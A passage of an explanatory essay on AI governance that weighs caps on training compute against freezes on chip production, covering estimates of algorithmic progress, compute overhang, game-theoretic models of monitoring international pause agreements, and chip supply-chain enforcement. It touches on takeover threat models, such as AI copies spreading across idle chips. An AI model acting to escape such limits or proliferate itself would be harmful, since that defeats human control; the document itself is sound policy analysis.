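*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *L*₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated each passing year as an increase in *N* and *D*, as though newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were, and estimated the yearly increases that best fitted the record. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given loss fell about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. They found no sign that algorithmic progress was speeding up. According to MIT CSAIL, they also found that growth in compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

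The estimate is shaky. It assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but those with the most chips may well have the best methods too. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors concedes the true rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The study also covers only pretraining, which leaves out much of what has improved models since.

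Newer estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the effects of training after pretraining. For each score level on a set of tests, it measures how quickly the least compute used to reach that level fell. The median fall is 16-fold a year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold, with weights the author chose by judgement. Each trend is fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI points out that the same method can produce absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

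Epoch AI's best guess is that better algorithms bring a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The author adds that the guess might be different on another day. Comparing just two models suggests a smaller gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

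The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to complete a run of the permitted size in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed halves every | Cap after two years (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
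| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 4 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 3 × 10²² | 8 |

A regulator could plausibly find everyone who owns 3,600 of these chips, but eight fit in a single server.

The bottom two rows describe matching an existing model's ability, which is easier than going beyond it. In a technique called distillation, a developer who is behind can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, known as the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher, so a cap meant to prevent models more capable than today's best would probably lose its effect more slowly than these rows suggest. But a cap set below today's largest training runs would leave the existing models available as teachers.

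Distillation also suggests that "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer. Epoch AI notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, yet efficiency gains of tenfold a year would compound to a millionfold between them. It attributes much of the difference to better training data, including text generated by other models.

### The acceleration of 2026

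The newest evidence is a record, published by Pachocki, of the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the results, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards.

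These figures don't give a new halving time, because bigger training runs and better methods both lower the loss. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that both arrived at once. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used chips it already had. If that is right, a cap on compute would have prevented part of the jump, and the rest came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can apply only once.

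The record is also an incomplete measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code was small. The 2026 break does not appear in two broader indices of AI capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers might explain the mismatch.

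### Whether new methods need large computers

A cap on compute also slows algorithmic progress if researchers need large experiments to find better methods, but if they need only a few machines, algorithms can keep improving and make the cap less effective.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) used the original papers to estimate how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who warned against siding with neo-Luddites.) A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-2. The Transformer, the 2017 design used in nearly all language models today, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, which eight H100s could do in under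 four hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the inventors used more compute than this. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. However, researchers with fewer chips would waste less computing power, as Chinese companies under export controls have had reason to do. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This seems right for any cap near the size of today's largest training runs. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times what Barnett projects a typical innovation will need in 2028.

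A method that takes few resources to invent may still need a large computer before it helps much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and the combined reduction from all those they tested was less than tenfold at small scale. The big exception was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower, harder level.

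Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the change of design produced a 352-fold saving. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text added another 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could explain. Much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions may therefore be a few inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers limited to small experiments might even overlook an invention as important as the Transformer, because it would not look impressive at that scale.

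This is the best evidence that a cap on compute slows algorithmic progress, but it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP at most to runs about 100,000 times larger. It also leaves out most of the effect of better data and of training after pretraining. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about a fifth of the gains over nine years, so the split between large and small inventions depends heavily on how the gains are counted.

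Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods work best at scale but thinks a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress only a little. He suspects that companies compare each year's methods with those of the previous year, when training runs were only a few times smaller. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company's methods appear to improve about threefold while its runs also grow threefold. At the old size, the new methods are still 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones. Companies could settle the matter by publishing such tests. Until they do, the evidence suggests that a cap on compute is more likely to slow algorithmic progress somewhat than to stop it.

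A limit on the total number of chips would probably slow progress in algorithms more than a cap on single training runs would, because it would also reduce the number of experiments. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore expects people who want to advance the frontier to need more chips than Barnett's figures suggest. But he still thinks a lasting halt would have to restrict some research as well as chips. His rough guess is that making such research a crime would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level.

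### When AI systems do the research

These estimates come from a time when people did the research. If AI systems take over that work, better algorithms will produce better AI researchers, which will produce better algorithms. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, even with no new chips, and a cap on training compute could fail within months. Published estimates of the efficiency gain fall both above and below that threshold. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would hold the process back, but does not rule out runaway improvement.

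After METR assessed how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of research without running short of compute for experiments. He thinks this refutes the view that compute is always a tight bottleneck, though it could still become one later.

AI labour may not be the cause, however. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once. Anthropic may have been late to train its models to reason on a large scale. That training takes a lot of compute, so a cap could limit it.

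If AI systems become the main researchers, the design of a restriction matters more. A cap on the size of each training run would leave a company free to use all its other chips to run AI researchers, which would look for ways to do more within the cap. A limit on the total stock of chips would restrict the AI researchers too, because they run on chips. It would therefore slow algorithmic progress much more than it would while people do the research.

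### Compute spent after training

A cap on training compute also does not cover what a model gains by thinking for longer during inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which do this, improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, though these models need more compute for inference.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around the time of this change on three of four measures. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, allowed models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools. This fits the idea that some of the recent gains depend on using a lot of compute for inference. Aguirre's second limit, on the speed at which a model runs, is an attempt to limit inference too. A limit on the total stock of chips would also cover inference, though less precisely.

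Pachocki's proposal to set limits by loss would account for better pretraining methods and data, which a cap in FLOP misses, but Kaplan notes that loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this omission from 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The first figure is 52 per cent of the second (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). If leading companies' models behave in the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

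### How low a limit would have to go

Suppose a dangerous ability would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, about 2,000 times the Grok 4 run. If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, developers would reach it in 2.8 years. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly all of the increase would have to come from better methods, and reaching it would take 6.3 years. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cap would delay the ability by only about a year, from 1.9 years to three. Each further tenfold cut in the cap adds about two years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and one year if it grows tenfold. These figures assume that the cap does not slow algorithmic progress at all, so they are somewhat pessimistic about how much delay it would bring. They also depend on the figure of 10³⁰ FLOP, which is a guess because nobody knows the real requirement.

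Some people think that human-level AI needs very little computing power. Yudkowsky and the researcher Steven Byrnes have both estimated that a good home computer could probably run an AI as generally capable as a person. The main reason for this view is a comparison with the human brain. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. One H100 runs at about that speed, and a top gaming card comes within a factor of about five. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so on this estimate a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty, a hundredth of a cap of 10²⁶. A hundred H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten months.

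The calculation is a good reason to think that far more efficient methods exist, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will find them. It leaves out the hundreds of millions of years that evolution had to prepare the brain for learning. People have also had fast computers at home for years without finding such methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small run by today's standards, algorithms had improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware had. Hobbyists have gained much less from better algorithms than large companies have.

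If home computers were enough to build dangerous AI, a cap that reliably prevented it would have to ban them. The most cautious proposals would allow only machines like those of about 1985, with half a megabyte of memory, which is stricter even than Berglas's plan. Most people would refuse, and with good reason while the danger at that scale is a guess. A more realistic policy would limit the large data centres that can train such a system soonest, though this would gain only some years. It would also have to keep the finished weights from spreading, since running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

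Another argument is that a limit set in the wrong range could be worse than none. An AI that takes care not to harm people has to do everything a careless one does and also work out whom its actions would affect, so it should need at least slightly more hardware. If the limit falls between the two amounts, people can build the careless kind but not the careful kind, and any powerful AI they build will be dangerous.

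A limit on compute could make disaster more likely, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose that with the limit there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody builds a powerful AI, which is then certain to be disastrous, and that without the limit the chance of somebody building one is 90 per cent. The limit then does harm only if fewer than one in nine of the unrestricted systems would be disastrous. Someone that confident in alignment has little reason to want a limit. If nobody knows how to build an aligned AI, extra hardware will not produce one by accident. This argument against a limit becomes important once researchers have an alignment method that works but needs more compute than the law allows. The right response then would be to raise the limit for systems that use the method.

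### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broader case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Governments had begun to use figures such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models needed extra scrutiny. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small new models were already outperforming much larger old ones, and a count of training FLOP missed improvements made after training. Reasoning models soon strengthened this last objection.

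The usual reply is that governments can revise a threshold. In the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination, rather than as a measure of danger in itself. Hooker also preferred thresholds that change with the technology over a number fixed in law.

Lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve works much better for a reporting duty than for a ban. Halving a reporting threshold means more paperwork for more companies, but halving the cap under a ban every few months would soon restrict universities and small firms. It would also outlaw training runs that were legal when people bought the chips for them. Legislators could write scheduled reductions into the law, but they would have to guess the rate. If they assumed that efficiency grows threefold a year and the true rate was tenfold,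 the cap would be about 11 times too high after two years. If the cap fell too fast, it would stop harmless work. Regularly testing models trained just below the cap would give regulators a better basis for moving it than any forecast of algorithmic progress.

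## Whether a slowdown stores up a sudden jump

A limit that delays dangerous AI by several years could still do harm if the progress it held back then arrived all at once. Opponents of every kind of slowdown raise this worry about compute overhang, the build-up of chips beyond what current AI uses. It is a good objection to a pause that lets chips accumulate, but a much weaker one to a restriction on the chips themselves.

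### How an overhang forms

The idea is older than the debate about pausing AI. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined a case in which computers kept getting faster while the software for human-like intelligence proved extremely hard to write. By the time somebody wrote it, there would be a vast amount of cheap computing power to run it on. Copies of the AI could spread across the existing machines, soon outnumber people, and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster.

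AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software for powerful AI is developed while hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI is then very expensive to run and stays rare for a while.

Suppose that one copy of an AI able to do a skilled person's job needs ten chips, and that the world has 10 million chips. If the software is developed today, the world can run a million copies at once, compared with 16 million if it is developed after the stock of chips has grown 16-fold.

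Some overhang appears even without a pause, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. For example, a company that trained an AI on 100,000 chips could use the same chips the next day to run 10,000 copies.

A pause could create an overhang even if few chips were idle, because companies could use their growing stock to serve customers, then switch much of it to training when the pause ended. Few chips seem to be idle at present. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that leading AI companies were worried they had bought too little compute.

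### Pausing AI and restricting chips

Pausing AI development and stopping chip production affect the stock of chips differently, though people often treat them as one policy. If compute doubles every six months, it doubles four times during a two-year pause on development, which leaves 16 times the original stock. If chip production stops for those two years, the stock does not grow.

| Policy for two years | Stock of compute at the end |
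|---|---|
| Pause on AI development, chips keep accumulating | 16 times the original |
| Pause on AI development, chips limited to one doubling a year | 4 times |
| Pause on AI development and halt to chip production | Unchanged |
| Halt to chip production, AI development continues | Unchanged |

The last policy also avoids a build-up of unused software, because developers can apply new methods as they find them. Under the third policy, researchers might still discover better methods during the pause and apply them all when it ends.

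Engineers could still design better chips during a halt to production, but factories would have to make those chips before anyone could use them. Making them would spread the effect over months or years.

The six-month doubling time is uncertain. It comes from the growth of training runs since the early 2010s. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this growth will slow, partly because investors want to see results from one expansion before they pay for a much larger one. If compute doubled only once a year, the stock of compute would quadruple during a two-year pause.

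### The 2023 debate about pauses

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about pausing AI. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that alignment depends on trial and error, in which researchers see how a model misbehaves, correct it and try again. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well, and would make the next step in capability after the pause dangerously large.

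1. Most proposals for a pause leave chip research alone, because chips have so many other uses.
2. From 2006 to 2021, the computing that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate it would rise 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold in 20 years.
3. If the pause ended all at once, companies could immediately train much stronger models for the same money.
4. Researchers would then have less time to find each model's faults, and the older models they trusted would be less help in aligning the new ones.

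Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps like this.

The growth in the second step comes only from better chips and would be about 1.7-fold over two years. If companies also kept buying more chips at the recent pace, it would be 16-fold. Most of the overhang from a short pause would therefore come from the additional chips, which a production limit would have prevented.

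The jump is also limited, because extra chips only return AI to roughly the level it would have reached without the pause. Belrose expected AI to improve gradually without a pause because each increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, and the same diminishing returns would soften the jump. By OpenAI's 2020 formula, 16 times the compute lowers a model's loss by about 13 per cent. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, at roughly 70 times the compute, but it took nearly three years. Companies might make the 16-fold increase in a few months once a pause ended.

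Belrose granted that lifting a pause gradually would help, but pointed out that the compute companies could legally use would still grow faster than usual. If compute normally doubles every six months, a two-year pause leaves the legal limit four doublings behind. To catch up over four years, the limit would have to double every four months, and to catch up over two years, every three months. A government could avoid this faster growth by letting the limit rise at the normal rate from the level where it was paused.

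Belrose doubted that politics would allow such a careful schedule, because countries that had not paused would be catching up and pressure would grow to lift the whole pause at once. This is the most convincing part of the argument, since a government that fears losing its lead is unlikely to wait four years.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worried that a pause would never end. He observed that governments and scientists had lifted some moratoriums quickly, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, while others had become permanent bans. He thought an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one. But an indefinite pause would also never lead to a sudden jump from overhang, because the jump happens when a pause ends. An opponent of pauses therefore has to decide whether an indefinite pause or a sudden jump is more likely.

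A bolder version of the overhang argument holds that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest models always need most of the world's chips and no single breakthrough can lead to thousands of them running at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought this approach would not keep progress gradual, because an AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might soon discover methods that let a thousand such AIs run on the same chips. The human brain's low power use suggests there is room for such methods. They also denied that building stronger AIs sooner would teach anyone how to make them care about the right things.

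They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. By early 2024 he was trying to raise $7 trillion for it, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who sincerely fears an overhang has a reason to want fewer chips, though Altman's inconsistency does not refute the argument.

### Evidence from cars, cables and chess

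If pauses usually led to sudden catch-up growth, other technologies should provide examples. Heninger (2023), in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no clear case. He was looking for technologies whose progress stopped for an external reason while an important input kept improving, and then quickly returned to its old trend.

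The closest example of a slowdown followed by a sudden jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They had not quite caught up with the old trend when progress stopped again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so this is a poor guide to a huge industry like AI.

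Optical cables fit the pattern, but their capacity stopped improving because the next design needed three changes to work together, not because an outside force held it back. Heninger also considered American Prohibition, which ended in 1933 after 13 years. He could not find good figures for the cost of making alcohol, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a burst of progress. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, he added that the United States navy might have had something like an overhang between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies had not.

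Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Similarly, when scientists ended the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that might stay illegal. A ban also reduces demand for what the banned technology uses. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so if they could not train new models, Nvidia would have less reason to design faster chips, and an overhang would grow more slowly than Belrose assumed.

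The search is reassuring, but less so than the number of graphs suggests, because the idea can only be tested on technologies that outsiders held back while their inputs improved, and Heninger names very few. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to think AI is more prone to overhang than cars or cables.

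*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the forum user hippke, used chess to measure the older kind of overhang, in which new software runs on old machines. hippke tested a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, with less and less computing power. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chips. hippke estimated that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replaced a rough conversion with measured speeds and moved the computer's date to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own day did not reach that level until about 2006, so the hardware was nearly ten years ahead of the software.

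This overhang did not lead to a sudden jump. Programmers improved chess software a little at a time and tested their changes by having programs play large numbers of quick games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of 1997. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke found that a 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match a 2021 version, while good home processors had become about eight times as fast. Software accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the improvement. These results support the claim that better methods let old chips do much more, which would still be true under a freeze on chips, but they are not evidence that those methods arrive all at once.

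### Why growing compute shortens an agreement

An overhang can also make cheating more tempting before a pause ends. Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan would use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would still leave a dangerous stock of chips and of published but forbidden software methods. It estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI would improve itself 25 times faster than it would have without the build-up. By 2040 it would do so about 600 times faster, so a year's progress might take less than a day. These figures are guesses about a distant future, but Li Gan, an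 economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled the same problem.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering of AI, to 1, when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Time, *t*, is in months. The leader's compute, *K*, and capability grow as follows:

*K* = *K*₀ × 2^(*t*/6)

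d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

In the first equation, compute doubles every six months. In the second, *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and φ measures how much AI speeds up that research, rising tenfold between *F* = 0 and *F* = 1. Because compute is raised to the power of one half, quadrupling it doubles the speed of progress. At full speed, going from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1 takes 18 months.

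The follower's capability, *B*, grows in two ways:

d*B*/d*t* = *r* × 2^(*t*/12) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + 0.106 × (*F* − *B*)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed *r* and speeds up as compute grows. The second is learning from the leader, which closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from this learning. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's judgement of the lag and the catch-up time. *The scramble* (2026), a plan for an emergency deal with China, contains a similar guess of 10 to 14 months, and lists the danger of stockpiled chips as an open question.

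If both countries pause and keep buying chips, the gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute. After 24 months it has 16 times as much, which makes its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by only about half because the extra chips do not help it learn from the leader any faster.

| Month of the pause | Compute, compared with the start | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating |
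|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.00 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.25 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.61 months | 0.044 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.10 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.74 months | 0.067 |

The catch-up time is also the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. A shorter window calls for more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Gan finds the breaking point by giving each outcome a value to each country:

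1. If both keep the agreement, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and its victim gets 0.6.
2. A cheat that the other side discovers in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0. Cheating therefore adds 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. For these to balance, the chance of discovery must be about 32 per cent.
3. With *m* discoveries a month on average and a window of *w* months, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). It reaches 32 per cent when *mw* = 0.383.
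4. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month.
5. The window must therefore last at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Both countries can prefer the agreement to a race until month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

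The agreement could last until month 25.5 if the follower matched the leader's safety research and both sides could verify it, because the agreement would then be safer and so worth more. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain possible until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would be left that the leader would restart before a follower that cheated could catch up.

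In this model, any steady growth in compute shortens the window, but the dates are only illustrations. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is just as arbitrary. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last until month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the basic cost. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those the model itself produces, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Doubling the length of the climb to 36 months moves the basic date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

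Two other assumptions deserve some doubt. Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the example a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the top level first. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to leave cheaters worse off on average, but a government that cheated would still go undetected about two times in three.

### What a freeze on chips would change

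A freeze on chips in both countries sets compute growth to zero. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the follower's catch-up time is about 15 months, however long the pause lasts. That is more than twice the 6.89 months the agreement needs, so the overhang would no longer end the agreement.

The freeze would have to start early. If it began after 12 months of accumulation, the catch-up time would stay at about ten months. If it began after 24 months, the catch-up time would stay at about six and a half months, which is already too short. The freeze would also fail if either country could make chips in secret.

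A freeze would remove one advantage of growing compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that waits a year and has four times the compute when it resumes. It then needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to match the progress it would have made at full speed, and can give the rest to safety research. In the paper's scenario, a laboratory that first works only on safety and then divides its compute this way faces an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

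If chips stayed frozen after the pause, the laboratory would still need half its compute for capability research, and the 18-month climb would take about 32 months. Researchers would have more time to work on safety at each level of capability, but people would also be exposed for longer to models that might be dangerous. In Gan's model, the freeze still looks better for an agreement between rivals, because spare compute for safety is of little use if the agreement collapses first.

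### When one country holds back alone

Gan also asks what happens if the leader restrains itself while the follower races. In that case, some restraint makes a catastrophe more likely. For the first column of figures, Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the top level, for example because the winner stops the other. For the second, Gan assumes that both countries continue until each reaches that level.

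| What the leader does | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
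| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent if there were no follower, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then has time to almost catch up, and both countries spend months running very dangerous systems. An early pause spent on safety research does much better because it comes while models are weaker and the research makes every later model safer.

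That pause has a large benefit only if the first arrival ends the danger. Otherwise, it lowers the risk just from 99 to 94 per cent, because the follower continues its own less careful programme. Gan's figures also start from a 75 per cent risk at full speed, which many people would reject.

The leader can gain time by slowing the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough proxy for restricting its chips, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens that time to 14.9 months. In Gan's scenario, a country that wanted time to pause would therefore gain more by keeping its methods secret than by restricting its rival's chips, but only because the follower gets most of its early progress by copying.

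## How a restriction on chips would be enforced

A freeze on chips can prevent an overhang only if governments find the chips that already exist and stop anyone from making more in secret. Supporters think governments could do this because chips, unlike software, are physical. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, draws about as much power as a small electric heater and comes from one of very few factories. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have much of it.

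### From silicon to data centre

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) is an early statement of this argument. It relies on the cost of chip factories, known as fabs. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a new fab doubles every four years, so fewer companies can afford one. In 2012 a leading fab cost between $5 billion and $10 billion, and Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company TSMC were all trying to make the most advanced chips. A leading fab now costs $20 billion or more. That is a much slower rise than Rock's law predicts, but fewer companies are competing anyway. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, and TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors.

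The supply chain for an AI chip has six main stages.

1. Companies such as Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic grow very pure silicon and slice it into discs called wafers.
2. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of the circuit onto a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, from a campaign group, puts their price at $200 million each and notes that they have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.
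3. A fab carries out this and hundreds of other steps over about three months, until the wafer holds dozens of finished processors.
4. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.
5. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a single base. TSMC dominates this stage too.
6. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, and data centre owners, mostly a few huge cloud companies, install them.

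Packaging and memory are the most useful places to count AI chips. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. A regulator could therefore limit packaging and memory with little effect on phones and laptops, whereas a limit on fabs would affect all advanced processors. Gwern could not have suggested this in 2012, because the first processors with high-bandwidth memory went on sale in 2015.

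No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. American designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). Several governments could each block production of the best chips, but a worldwide limit would need China's consent, because China is building its own supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites differing assessments of China's progress, one that its chipmaking is "generations behind" and another that its chips are approaching recent Western designs.

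### What governments would declare, count and forbid

In a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including the military, could use to train an AI. Governments would lower the ceiling over the years to make up for better algorithms, and they would track every graphics processor sold. Yudkowsky did not say how high the ceiling should be or how rivals could check each other's compliance.

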